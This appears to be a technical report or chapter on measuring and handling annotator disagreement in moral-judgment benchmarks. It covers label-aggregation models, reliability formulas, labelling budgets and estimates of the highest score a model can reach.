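2. Compare each annotator's answers with the provisional labels, and record how often the annotator gives each answer to items of each kind. This table of rates is the annotator's confusion matrix.
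3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each label on each item, so that reliable annotators count for more.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the probabilities stop changing.

The calculation in the third step is:

probability of a label ∝ how common the label is × the chance of each annotator's answer if that label is true

Suppose half of all items are wrong acts, annotators A and B are right 60% of the time, and C is right 90% of the time. A and B answer "wrong" and C answers "not wrong". The score for "wrong" is .5 × .6 × .6 × .1 = .018, and the score for "not wrong" is .5 × .4 × .4 × .9 = .072. Dividing .072 by the sum of the two scores gives "not wrong" a probability of 80%, so C's answer outweighs the other two.

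MACE, a later method by Hovy and colleagues, models annotator errors more simply. It assumes that every item has one true label, and that an annotator either gives that label or "spams", answering from habit regardless of the item. An annotator's competence is the probability that they don't spam on a given item. Someone with a competence of .8 who picks "not wrong" in three out of four spam answers would label a wrong act correctly with probability .8 + .2 × .25 = .85, and an innocent act with probability .8 + .2 × .75 = .95. The software searches for the competences, habits and true labels that make the observed answers most probable.

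Both methods work well when there is a true label and mistakes are independent. On moral items, they can score a minority view as incompetence. Suppose ten annotators agree on 80 of 100 items and split eight to two on the other 20, with the same two always in the minority. Each of those two matches the consensus 80% of the time. Someone who answers 60 items carefully and clicks at random on 40 would also match it about 80% of the time. If competence is measured by agreement with the consensus, the thoughtful dissenters and the random clicker get similar scores.

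However, the random clicker's departures from the consensus are scattered, while the two dissenters depart from it on the same 20 items in the same direction. Dawid and Skene's method can't use this difference because it assumes that annotators' errors are unrelated once the true label is known. A builder should therefore check whether low-scoring annotators agree with one another before removing any of them.

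In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) tested methods for combining labels on simulated data from 150 annotators, a fifth of whom belonged to a minority group. Each of 500 items received five labels. As the groups disagreed on more items, majority voting, Dawid and Skene's method and MACE remained accurate about the majority's views but became less accurate about the minority's. The paper's own method, also called NUTMEG, modifies MACE so that each group has its own true label for each item. Its estimates of competence correlated at .81 with the simulated annotators' actual competence, compared with .58 for MACE.

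This test favored NUTMEG because the simulated people fitted its assumptions exactly. Everyone in a group held the same view, and the software was given each person's group. Real moral opinions vary within demographic groups, so the improvement on a moral benchmark would probably be smaller unless the builder could group annotators by their moral outlook.

### Two treatments of moral foundation labels

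Researchers have applied these ideas to datasets in which annotators mark the moral foundations that a text expresses. This task differs from judging whether an act is wrong, but annotators also disagree on it a lot. Because they can mark several foundations at once, raw agreement must be interpreted carefully. Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out in *Multi-Label Agreement* that annotators can inflate it by leaving the same irrelevant labels unmarked.

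Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, used a version of Dawid and Skene's method on more than 250,000 annotations of tweets, news and Reddit comments. They treated each moral foundation as a separate yes-or-no question. Their model starts with the assumption that an annotator is right about 80% of the time, but this assumption has only as much weight as two or three labels. For each text, the model estimates the probability that the foundation is present.

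They estimated that the average annotator missed a foundation 52.7% of the time when it was present and marked it 10.1% of the time when it was absent. Suppose three such annotators read a text, and a fifth of all texts express care. If only one marks care, the probability that it is present is 29%, and if two do, it is 76%. A majority vote would record these cases as "no" and "yes" and lose the uncertainty.

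Skorski and Landowska say that their method captures "inherent human disagreement", but its probabilities express uncertainty about a single true answer. A probability of 29% therefore does not mean that 29% of people would see care in the text. The uncertainty disappears as votes accumulate. If 100 annotators are each right 60% of the time and they split 60 to 40, the formula gives the majority's answer a probability above 99.9%. A benchmark whose labels represent the distribution of opinion should report the 60 to 40 split instead.

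Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022), in *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*, tried removing noisy data altogether. They used two measures of noise. Entropy measures how spread out an item's labels are:

entropy = −Σ (share of each label × log of that share)

Entropy is 0 for the unanimous salesperson item. With base-2 logarithms, it is .99 for the birthday item, just below the maximum of 1 for two possible answers.

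The silhouette coefficient applies to a single label. A language model turns each text into a point in space, so that similar texts are close together. If a is the text's average distance from other texts with the same label, and b is its average distance from texts with the nearest other label, then:

silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

If a text's average distance is a = .8 to texts with the same label and b = .4 to texts with the closest other label, its label gets a silhouette of −.5, because the text is more similar to texts with a different label. Unlike filtering by entropy, filtering by silhouette can remove one annotator's label and keep the others on the same text.

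Mokhberian and colleagues compared a classifier trained without the noisiest data with one trained after removing the same amount of data at random. Dropping labels with low silhouette scores improved performance on all three datasets. Dropping items with high entropy helped clearly on the tweets, slightly on the Reddit comments and not at all on the news articles. In the news data, each annotator had looked for only one foundation, so differences between their labels did not necessarily mean they disagreed.

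The improvement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Mokhberian and colleagues filtered each dataset before dividing it into training and test data, which removed difficult cases from the test as well. A classifier could score higher on such a test without having learned more. A filter might also delete labels that reflect annotators' own views. In one of their examples, the labels for a tweet celebrating the arrest of six police officers depend on whether the annotator supports the police. They warn that filtering may remove the judgments of particular groups, and suggest safeguards such as giving priority to data from minorities.

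### Error to remove or information to keep

On the traditional view, each question has one correct label, and annotators disagree because some of them get it wrong. Removing these errors or averaging them out should bring the labels closer to the truth. This view is plausible when the question has a definite answer, such as whether the man in the story cancelled the dinner.

The opposing view, often called human label variation or perspectivism, is that several labels for one item can be equally defensible. Perspectivism adds that datasets and models should preserve individual annotators' points of view. For moral items, *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) supports this view with value pluralism, the theory that people can reasonably hold different and conflicting values. It also cites research on naïve realism, the tendency to regard one's own opinions as objective and those of opponents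 as biased. A benchmark builder who belongs to the majority may therefore be too quick to see the minority's answers as mistakes.

Some evidence favours the traditional view, at least for labels of moral language. In *The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025), five people with the same instructions read 150 passages and decided whether each used moral values to support a demand. The two students answered yes for 23% to 24% of the passages, while the three experts averaged 38% and agreed with one another more. Much of this gap probably came from different readings of the definition, which training could reduce. But the experts worked on the same project, so they may have learned one another's habits as well as the definition.

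Some disagreement also comes from the text itself. Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, found that features such as complexity, emotion and irony explained 18% of the variation in disagreement across tweets, 10% across Reddit comments and 3% across arguments labelled for human values. Complexity mattered most in all three. Clearer writing might therefore reduce disagreement, but these figures give little reason to expect it to remove most of it.

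The best evidence that disagreement between annotators is partly systematic is that it can be predicted. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) trained models on tweets that 23 annotators had labelled for moral foundations. A model given only the text predicted individual labels with an average F1 of 62.6%. Adding each annotator's general tendency to use each label raised this to 66.8%, and letting the model learn how each annotator read the text raised it to 72.8%. The first addition resembles level noise, and the second resembles stable pattern noise. Random slips could not have been predicted from an annotator's other labels, so a good part of the disagreement must have been systematic.

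The predictable disagreement was not necessarily moral, though, because an annotator who consistently misunderstands "loyalty" is just as predictable as one who values loyalty highly. Some groups of annotators also labeled no tweets in common, so part of what the model learned about them may reflect the topics they worked on.

There is still little evidence on whether moral disagreement persists after clarification. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, the three annotators often disagreed about the right action even though they all had a description of the consequences. The study had no comparison group without the description, so it can't show how much disagreement the description removed.

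*Just wrong?* comes closer to testing the effect of discussion. It investigates moral dumbfounding, in which people maintain a moral judgment without being able to give reasons for it. In one of its studies, 181 people judged four scenarios as wrong, neutral or OK, then judged them again after discussing their reasons. The published totals imply an average pairwise agreement of .554 before discussion and .557 after. In another study, the share of participants who called one act wrong fell from 30% to 19%, but pairwise agreement on that act rose only from .34 to .35. These discussions were meant to examine each person's reasons, so a discussion in which opponents try to persuade each other might have a different effect.

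For verdicts on acts, this evidence favours keeping conflicting votes unless there is a specific reason to think a vote is mistaken, such as a failed attention check or the annotator later rejecting their own answer. Being outvoted is not such a reason, because a careful person with unusual values would be outvoted too.

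## Collecting labels with less noise

After annotators have answered, a benchmark builder can do little about noise except delete answers, which risks deleting real opinions. It is safer to reduce noise beforehand through the number of annotators and items, the question format and the rules on discussion.

### How many annotators per item

Averaging several people's ratings cancels part of the noise in each. Psychologists describe the result by its reliability, which is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between items. The Spearman-Brown formula, which dates from 1910, predicts how reliability grows with the number of annotators, k:

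reliability of k annotators = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the reliability of one annotator's ratings. If r is .40, then 40% of the variance is real and 60% is noise. Averaging five independent ratings cuts the noise from 60 to 12 and leaves the real variance at 40, so the reliability is 40/52, or .77. With ten annotators it is 40/46, or .87, and with twenty it is .93.

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the formula on 353 word pairs that 13 people had rated for similarity. Single ratings had a reliability of .59, from which the formula predicts .95 for the average of 13. When they had new workers rate all the pairs twice more, the two new sets of averages agreed at .94. Predictions from only two ratings per pair were also close, so a builder can estimate r in a small pilot. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark of creative drawing, uses the same formula to plan its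 ratings. Earlier ratings of drawings had a reliability of .39 for one rater, so the formula predicts .84 for the average of eight. According to James, researchers in psychology and medicine often regard values above .75 as strong. If r is .40, averaging the ratings of five annotators is enough to exceed .75.

The formula assumes that additional raters are as reliable as the existing ones and agree with them equally well, as *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) notes in applying it to AI judges. A builder who runs the pilot with philosophy students and then hires crowdworkers therefore can't rely on the pilot's r. The formula also applies only to averages of ratings, and Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes on yes-or-no questions. For those votes, the benefit of adding voters depends on how divided people are.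 The majority of five voters matches the population's majority answer 99% of the time on an item that splits 90 to 10, but 68% of the time on one that splits 60 to 40.

### More items or more annotators

With a fixed budget, more annotators per item means fewer items. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated this trade-off using five sets of labels for online comments, chatbot conversations and tweets. It compared two simulated models, one that answered as the annotators did and one that did the same with 30% noise mixed in. The table shows the smallest budget needed to distinguish the models at the usual level of statistical significance, for two metrics. Accuracy compares majority answers, while total variation adds up the differences between two label distributions.

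| Labels | Accuracy: total labels | Accuracy: labels per item | Total variation: total labels | Total variation: labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, 5 answers | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, 12 answers | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

Based on these results, Korn and Welty (2026) think in *Building better AI benchmarks* that one, three or five raters per item are often too few, that builders often need more than ten, and that about 1,000 labels in total can be enough. The advice to use more than ten raters suits benchmarks that score label distributions. For majority votes, Korn and Welty recommend adding items instead of raters.

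The figure of 1,000 labels is optimistic for a moral benchmark. At 120 labels per item it covers eight items, and the budget in the last row covers one. Eight stories can't cover promises, theft, loyalty and medical care, though so few items can work in a simulation that draws every item from the same distribution. Rival models are also likely to differ by less than the two in the simulation. The confidence intervals for total variation were narrowest with one to eight labels per item, so the best number of labels per item depends on the statistical method as well as the metric.

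Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, proved that one label per item is best for finding the more accurate of two models on yes-or-no items, provided the budget is large enough. Collecting three labels per item instead of one makes the better model's expected lead at most 1.5 times as large, but labelling three times as many items helps more because it shrinks the random error by a factor of √3 (about 1.73). The proof assumes that annotators lean towards the majority answer on every item and that their errors do not systematically favour the worse model.

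Studies of human ratings have found mixed results on whether to spend a fixed budget on more items or on more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make comparisons more reproducible for the same budget.

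A hypothetical example shows what a builder gains and loses with each layout. Suppose the builder can collect 10,000 labels, and on every item 75% of the population gives the majority answer. Model A matches the majority on 85% of items and model B on 82%. On 8% of items only A matches it, and on 5% only B does.

| | 10,000 items, 1 label each | 400 items, 25 labels each |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels that match the population's majority | 75% | 99.7% |
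| Model A's expected score | 67.5% | 84.8% |
| A's expected lead over B | 1.5 points | 3.0 points |
| Standard error of the lead | 0.4 points | 1.8 points |
| Chance that A scores higher | over 99.9% | about 94% |
| Standard error of one item's 75% share | 43 points | 9 points |

Single labels give a more reliable ranking of the models, but a score of 67.5% badly understates how often A agrees with the majority. Single labels also can't show which items divide people. Dorner and Hardt therefore make an exception for builders who need to know a model's exact accuracy, and another for when the items themselves are expensive.

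The second exception probably applies to most moral benchmarks, because someone has to write and check the stories. Under the assumptions of the example, three labels per item are better than one if producing an item costs more than about 1.2 times as much as a label. If an item costs ten times as much as a label, seven labels per item is best. A benchmark builder who wants both a ranking and information about how labelers disagree could collect five labels on each of 1,000 items and 25 on each of another 200, chosen at random.

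The number of different people matters too, because an annotator who is severe on one item tends to be severe on the next. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) reports similar simulations that accounted for who gave each label. Workers had labelled the toxic comments in batches of 20. When the simulation kept these batches together, telling two models apart by accuracy took 2,500 labels instead of 500. A sample of 500 people who give 20 labels each represents the target population much better than 20 people who give 500 each.

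### The question and the instructions

A rating shows how wrong people think an act is, but some people rate everything more harshly. Paired comparisons, which ask which of two acts is worse, remove that difference. In the invented audit of four annotators, A's ratings averaged 8 for cancelling the dinner and 5 for reading the messages, while C's averaged 6 and 3. A rated each act two points higher than C did, but both would pick the cancelled dinner as worse. However, a comparison does not show whether either act is wrong, and comparing every pair among 100 acts would take 4,950 comparisons.

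The retests of moral judgment don't show whether ratings or comparisons are more stable, because Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong collected ratings of dilemmas, while Boerstler and colleagues collected choices about kidney allocation and used different measures. A fair test would have the same people judge the same acts in both formats. Since ratings and comparisons can rank the same acts in opposite orders, a builder should use the format that matches the model's task, such as comparisons for a system that helps allocate kidneys.

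Instructions should make clear what the question means and leave the moral judgment to the annotators. For the birthday item, they could specify whether to judge the act or the man's character, and whether to give one's own view or guess what most people think. Telling annotators that promises to family outrank visits from friends would also raise agreement, but the labels would then reflect the builder's opinion.

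Dorner and Hardt advise first collecting several labels per item on a small sample, then using the disagreements to revise the instructions and the choice of annotators. Revising the items may matter even more. In the language data that Chew and colleagues analysed, the rate at which labels departed from the consensus varied about six times as much between items as between annotators, measured as variance on the log-odds scale. This ratio is rough because there were only four annotators.

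An "it depends" option can reduce noise from people who are undecided. Suppose that of 100 people, 50 firmly think an act is wrong, 30 firmly think it isn't, and 20 are undecided. If the undecided must pick a side and do so at random, the expected split is 60 to 40, and about 10% of answers will reverse in a retest. If they can choose "it depends" and do so both times, the split is 50, 30 and 20, and no answers reverse.

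Annotators may choose "it depends" because the story lacks a fact, because both answers seem equally good, or because they want to finish quickly. Offering "I would need to know more", with a box for the missing fact, and "neither answer is clearly better" as separate options would distinguish the first two reasons. The box should also deter some annotators who are in a hurry. Models would then need the same options as the annotators.

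### Whether annotators may discuss

Discussion may expose misreadings and overlooked facts, or it may lead people to copy the majority. There is little direct evidence about how it affects moral verdicts. The discussions in *Just wrong?* left agreement almost unchanged, but a group that has to reach a joint verdict might behave differently.

Conformity is a problem because it makes a panel look more reliable than it is. If the errors of any two annotators correlate at c, then:

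effective number of annotators = k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

With a c of .2, ten annotators are equivalent to 10/2.8, or about 3.6, independent ones, and a panel of any size is equivalent to no more than five.

Written reasons can give annotators some of the benefits of discussion with less pressure to conform. In *VariErr NLI*, annotators reviewed everyone's explanations two months later, without knowing who had written them. They found errors of their own on 37.6% of the items, and peer review led to rejections on 51.6%. These were questions about language, where a label can be plainly wrong. Chew and colleagues found that the rate at which people rejected their own labels varied widely between annotators but hardly at all between items, so a rejection may partly reflect how self-critical the annotator is.

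For moral items, annotators could vote privately and write down a reason. They could then read other people's reasons, without seeing the tally, and vote privately again. A second group could see only the tally between its two votes. If the tally alone moves as many people towards the majority as the reasons do, conformity could explain the whole change. Another vote a week later would show whether the change lasts. The builder should keep the first votes in any case, because they are the only independent ones.

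### A plan for repeats and wordings

Repeating items measures noise but does little to reduce it. In the invented audit, the total squared noise was 6, of which 1 came from the occasion. Averaging in a second annotator would cut the 6 to 3, while asking the same annotator twice would cut it only to 5.5. Repeats should therefore take up a small part of the budget. The following plan suits 500 annotators who give 20 verdicts each:

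1. Write two wordings of every item that state the same facts, such as "missed" and "abandoned" for the birthday dinner. Give each annotator one of them at random, and randomise the order of the items and of the answer options.
2. After a week, invite everyone back and repeat the first four items that each person saw, in the same order, before showing anything new.
3. Show half of the returning annotators exactly what they saw before. Show the other half the alternative wording, with everything else unchanged.
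4. Compare how often verdicts reverse in the two halves.

Many annotators will not come back for the second round. Of the 30 who started the first of Abercrombie and colleagues' four tasks, only 16 completed both rounds of all four. If 60% return, the plan yields 1,200 repeated verdicts. If 14% of verdicts reverse when the wording stays the same and 20% reverse when it changes, then by the earlier formula the wording affects about .06/.72, or 8%, of people's verdicts on a typical item. The standard error of that 8% is about three percentage points, or somewhat more because each person supplies four of the verdicts.

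Each session also needs attention checks. In each session, Boerstler and colleagues included two pairs of patients in which one patient would lose years of life from the transplant, and they discarded the session if the participant failed either check.

Rotating the wordings exposes a bias that all annotators would otherwise share. With only five annotators per item, though, the effect will be visible as an average over many items and not on any single one. To measure it at all, the builder has to keep every individual label, together with the conditions under which the annotator gave it:

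| Annotator | Item | Wording | First option | Position | Round | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K417 | Dinner | "missed" | Wrong | 3 | 1 | Not wrong |
| K417 | Dinner | "abandoned" | Wrong | 3 | 2 | Wrong |
| R052 | Dinner | "abandoned" | Not wrong | 11 | 1 | Wrong |

Each annotator's code should be random, not an account number from the hiring platform, and should stay the same across items and rounds. Public benchmarks often omit these codes, as Pandita and colleagues note in their 2026 study, so no one can check how much a result depends on a few annotators. Dorner and Hardt add that if builders release only majority labels, other researchers can't study the disagreement or combine the votes differently.

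### What more labels cannot repair

Suppose single ratings of an act scatter by two points around their average, and the average is one point too high because only one party tells the story. Extra annotators reduce only the scatter:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²/k = 1 + 4/k

The error is 5 with one annotator, 1.4 with ten and 1.04 with a hundred. Beyond ten annotators, most of what remains is bias.

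Adding annotators doesn't supply a missing fact either. If the birthday item does not mention other guests, a thousand annotators will produce a precise estimate of the verdicts people give when they have to guess about them.

Adding votes also doesn't remove a real moral split. If 55% of the population blames the man for cancelling and the rest blame nobody, a panel of 1,001 would label him in the wrong more than 99.9% of the time, but 45% of the population would still disagree with the label.

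## Calculating the highest score a model could reach

If 55% of the population blames the man who cancelled dinner, the oracle will almost always match the label from a panel of 1,001 but will match a single random voter only 55% of the time. The ceiling therefore depends on both how many people labelled each item and how divided they are.

### The ceiling for a yes-or-no test set

Suppose a share p of the population gives the more common answer to a yes-or-no item. The oracle always gives that answer. If the gold label is one random person's answer, the oracle matches it with probability p. If the gold label is the majority of three people, the oracle earns the point when all three give the common answer or when exactly two do, which can happen in three ways:

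chance of matching three people's majority = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

When p is .80, this is .512 + .384, or 89.6%. For five people the formula is p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)². The ceiling of a test set is the average of its items' ceilings. In the invented set below, most items are clear, some are disputed and a few are close.

| Share of items | p | Pairwise agreement | Ceiling, one label | Ceiling, three labels | Ceiling, five labels |
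|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | .95 | 90.5% | 95.0% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| 25% | .80 | 68.0% | 80.0% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 15% | .60 | 52.0% | 60.0% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| Whole set | | 79.1% | 86.0% | 91.7% | 93.7% |

With three labels per item, the oracle loses 8.3 points, and 5.3 of them come from the 15% of items that are close. Extra labels reduce the loss on close items slowly, so even 25 labels per item would raise the ceiling only to 97.7%.

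The same reasoning works for other metrics. Suppose a model predicts the share of annotators who answer "yes", and its score is the average gap between its prediction and the actual share. The oracle predicts the population's true share, but the votes of five people rarely match it exactly. On this test set, the oracle would be off by 10.4 percentage points on average, so no model should be expected to score close to zero.

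### Whether annotator agreement is the ceiling

Many researchers have assumed that a model can't agree with people more often than people agree with one another. On the invented test set, two people agree 79.1% of the time, but the oracle matches a random person 86.0% of the time. Two people disagree whenever exactly one of them gives the less common answer, and the oracle never gives it. On a single item:

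oracle's match with one person − pairwise agreement = p − [p² + (1 − p)²] = (1 − p)(2p − 1)

This gap is never negative. It is zero when everyone agrees or when opinion is evenly split, and it reaches its maximum of 12.5 points when opinion splits 75 to 25.

A model could score higher than a human annotator on these items. A new annotator would match the three-person labels on 83.0% of them, almost nine points below the oracle, because the annotator would sometimes hold the minority view.

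Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, tried to find the source of the assumption that a system cannot score higher than the agreement between human annotators. They quote six papers that state it without citing a source, and a professional literature search service could not find one either. They also found 20 systems, reported in six other papers, that scored higher than the annotators' agreement.

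Some of those 20 cases may be weaker than they look, because researchers often measure agreement between annotators with kappa and system performance with F1. If "yes" and "no" are equally common in the invented test set, its pairwise agreement of 79.1% corresponds to a kappa of only .58. A model with an F1 of .70 would seem to beat the annotators, although it would match them less often than they match one another. Boguslav and Cohen justify the comparison by noting that kappa equals F1 when chance agreement is near zero, as when annotators mark phrases in a long text, but chance agreement on yes-or-no verdicts is not near zero.

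Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided this problem by measuring people and models with the same metric in simulations. Two simulated annotators answered "yes" or "no" at random, with probabilities that depended on one feature of the item. Each labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled 100 test items. A simple statistical model trained on these labels agreed with the annotators at an average F1 of .67 (kappa about .35), while the annotators agreed with each other at an F1 of .58 (kappa about .16).

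Because both annotators followed the same rule, the simulation applies equally to one annotator who labels the test items twice. A model can therefore also score higher than the rate at which a person repeats their own answers.

Richie and colleagues then varied the conditions by giving the annotators different leanings, making their answers steadier, hiding from the model a feature that the annotators used, and making the model's answers partly random. The model beat the annotators' agreement with each other in 46 of 54 combinations. In all eight exceptions the model lacked the hidden feature, and in seven its answers were also partly random. Larger differences between the annotators increased the model's lead, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other.

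These results may also explain why people kept believing that annotator agreement limits a model's score. Older models missed much of what people respond to, so they usually scored below annotator agreement. Low agreement also tends to go with low scores, both in the simulations and in the systems that Boguslav and Cohen collected, and this correlation is easy to mistake for a limit.

In *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels*, Foley (2018) argues for a limit closer to human performance, because a classifier that outperforms a reasonable simulation of a person may only be learning noise in the dataset. Foley's test case was 343 web pages that people had rated for controversy. The best published system had an AUC of .856 (AUC is the chance of ranking a controversial page above an uncontroversial one). Simulated human labelling produced median AUCs from .639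 to .890, depending on how Foley modelled the noise. Foley concluded that researchers had got all they could from the dataset.

With so few pages, it may well be impossible to tell good systems apart. But every system in the simulation answers with human-like noise, which the oracle would not have. Noise in the test labels can't help a model that has never seen them, so a score above the oracle's is suspicious. A score between a person's and the oracle's can reflect skill at predicting people's answers.

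Papers still report agreement between pairs of people alongside a model's agreement with the group's majority or average. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) uses the 57.6% agreement between pairs of annotators as a "human ceiling", although its AI judge matched the majority of the four annotators on 67.9% of items. *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can rate scientific figures, distinguishes the two measures more carefully. Pairs of people gave ratings within one point of each other 71.5% of the time, while a model came within one point of the average rating 93.4% of the time. The paper notes that these are different quantities and that the higher percentage does not make the model superhuman.

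### What pairwise agreement reveals about the ceiling

Papers often report pairwise agreement without the vote counts for each item. Pairwise agreement alone gives only a range for the highest score a model could reach, because the same amount of disagreement could come from sharp division on a few items or a little dissent on every item.

The ceiling equals the pairwise agreement, A, only at the bottom of the range, where everyone agrees on some yes-or-no items and opinion is exactly even on the rest. On an even item, two people agree half the time. The oracle also matches the gold label half the time, however many people vote, because an even split gives no information about which side will win the vote.

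At the top of the range, every item is equally divided. Solving A = p² + (1 − p)² for p gives:

p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

If A is .791, p is .881, and the formula for three labels gives a ceiling of 96.1%. Spreading the disagreement across items raises the ceiling because even a slight majority lets the oracle match the label much more often. An item that splits people 60–40 has a pairwise agreement of 52%, only slightly above the 50% of an evenly split item, but the oracle matches its three-person label 64.8% of the time instead of 50%.

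| | All disagreement on even items | The invented test set | Disagreement spread equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 58.2% unanimous, 41.8% even | 60% at .95, 25% at .80, 15% at .60 | All at .881 |
| Pairwise agreement | 79.1% | 79.1% | 79.1% |
| Ceiling, one label | 79.1% | 86.0% | 88.1% |
| Ceiling, three labels | 79.1% | 91.7% | 96.1% |
| Ceiling, five labels | 79.1% | 93.7% | 98.6% |
| Three people all agree | 68.7% | 68.7% | 68.7% |
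| Four people split 2 to 2 | 15.7% | 9.8% | 6.6% |

Three labels per item can't show which of these datasets a builder has, because with three people and two answers, pairwise agreement determines how often all three agree:

unanimous share = 1 − 1.5 × (1 − A)

If "yes" and "no" are equally common, the three datasets produce the same tallies. With a fourth label, the tallies differ, because even splits are more than twice as common in the first dataset as in the last.

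*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) proves that if each item has t labels, all the tallies can reveal about how q varies between items is the averages of q, q², and so on up to qᵗ, where q is the share of people who answer "yes" to an item. Four labels per item therefore narrow the range of possible ceilings but don't determine the exact one. With enough four-vote tallies from the invented test set, a builder could place the three-label ceiling between 88.6% and 93.4%, compared with 79.1% to 96.1% from pairwise agreement alone.

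Some researchers pick one end of the range without saying so. In *TripScore* (2025), a travel-planning benchmark, people chose among three answers, and pairs of them agreed 71.7% of the time. *TripScore* assumes that everyone is equally reliable on every item and derives a "human reliability ceiling" of 83.9%. As a check, it compares the predicted share of unanimous items with the actual share, 59.0%, and finds a close match. But with three people per item, 71.7% agreement means that at least 57.5% of items must be unanimous, so the check could hardly have failed. If the disagreement were concentrated on evenly split items, the ceiling could be as low as 71.7%.

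For items with more than two answers, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) prove a simple upper bound in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*. Annotators' average accuracy against the true labels can't exceed √A, as long as one annotator being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. If the "true" label is the population's most common answer, that accuracy is also the oracle's score against one random label. When A is .791, the bound is 88.9%, slightly looser than the 88.1% in the table. Xu and colleagues use the bound to judge annotators, and under their assumptions, a model that matches the majority labels more often than √A is probably more accurate than the average annotator.

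### Estimating the ceiling from tallies

A builder who has the tallies might treat the votes on each item as the population's opinion. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) includes a proof that, when the shares are exactly right, the average share of people in the minority is an unbiased estimate of the lowest possible error rate. But with few votes per item, this method makes the ceiling too high. Three people can't split evenly, so an item that divides the population evenly gets a tally of 3 to 0 or 2 to 1, and its majority share averages 75% instead of 50%. For the invented test set, three-vote tallies would give a one-label ceiling of almost 90%, when the true figure is 86%.

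Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026) show in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* how this bias shrinks with more labels per item. It is inversely proportional to the number of labels on clear items, but only to the square root of that number on items where labels split almost evenly. They calculate a bias of less than 0.3 percentage points for a set of photographs with about 50 labels each and hardly any doubtful cases. The bias could be larger on a moral benchmark with five labels per item and many close calls.

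Lourie and colleagues designed a correction for small tallies, which they call BEST. It first learns from the whole dataset how divided items tend to be, then uses that to interpret each tally. The steps below apply it to the invented test set with three labels per item, assuming that "yes" and "no" are equally common:

1. Count the votes for each answer on each item. Here 68.7% of the items are unanimous and the rest split 2 to 1.
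2. Assume that the items' label distributions follow a Dirichlet distribution, a formula for how common each possible division of opinion is. It has one parameter per answer, and low parameters mean that most items are nearly unanimous. Choose the parameters that make the observed tallies most probable. Here both are about .36. The result is the prior.
3. Add each item's votes to the parameters. An item that split 2 to 1 now has parameters of 2.36 and 1.36. This is the item's posterior, which describes how plausible each label distribution is once the votes are known.
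4. Draw one label distribution for each item from its posterior. Let the oracle answer on that basis, and score it against the real gold labels.
5. Repeat the fourth step 2,000 to 10,000 times and average the scores.

In this example, the oracle matches 97.6% of the unanimous labels and 72.1% of the others, so the estimated ceiling is 89.6%, compared with a true ceiling of 91.7%.

The estimate would be the same for all three datasets in the previous table because their three-vote tallies are the same. It would be 10.5 points too high for the first dataset and 6.5 points too low for the last. Three labels per item give little information about how disagreement is distributed across items, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed Dirichlet shape. Real datasets are unlikely to be as extreme as the first or last, so the error should usually be smaller.

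Lourie and colleagues tested BEST on simulated data for which they knew the oracle's score. When the data resembled their own anecdotes, which have a median of eight votes each, the estimated accuracy was off by 0.1% of its value. With three annotators per item, the error was 1.1% for accuracy and 3.1% for F1. When the true distribution was a mixture of several Dirichlets, the error for accuracy was again 1.1%. These results are reassuring, but the simulations seem to have tested few labels and a wrong prior separately, and the estimate suffers most when both are present.

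BEST also assumes that annotators vote independently and that the number of votes does not depend on the verdict. Forum data may break both assumptions, because readers may copy earlier comments and divisive stories may attract more votes. Copying makes opinion look more united than it is, which raises the estimated ceiling. The method also returns a precise-looking figure however little data it has. One example on the Allen Institute for AI's free online version, *What's the BEST performance on your data?*, gives a ceiling of 88.78% for a dataset of two items with four votes each.

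The method used to calculate the ceiling can determine whether a model appears to have room to improve. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, compared several methods on texts that people had labelled for emotion, with an average of 3.4 labels per text. For seven categories, the ceiling against one random annotator was 74.2% using raw vote shares and 60.9% using a method that corrects strongly for small samples. A standard classifier scored 61.2%, which is 13 points below the first ceiling and slightly above the second.

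Inoshita treats a score above the estimated ceiling as a sign that the estimate is wrong, not that the model is superhuman. The only claim that held under every method was that at least a third of the classifier's errors were unavoidable. Inoshita also found that a single Dirichlet prior can't represent a dataset that mixes nearly unanimous items with split ones, and used a mixture of several instead. Moral benchmarks probably need the same change, since many combine obvious wrongs with real dilemmas.

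Two other methods assume no particular prior. Tian and colleagues estimate the averages of q, q² and so on from the tallies, then search for a distribution of opinion that fits them. A benchmark builder could adapt this search to find the highest and lowest ceilings consistent with those averages, which gives the range of 88.6% to 93.4%.

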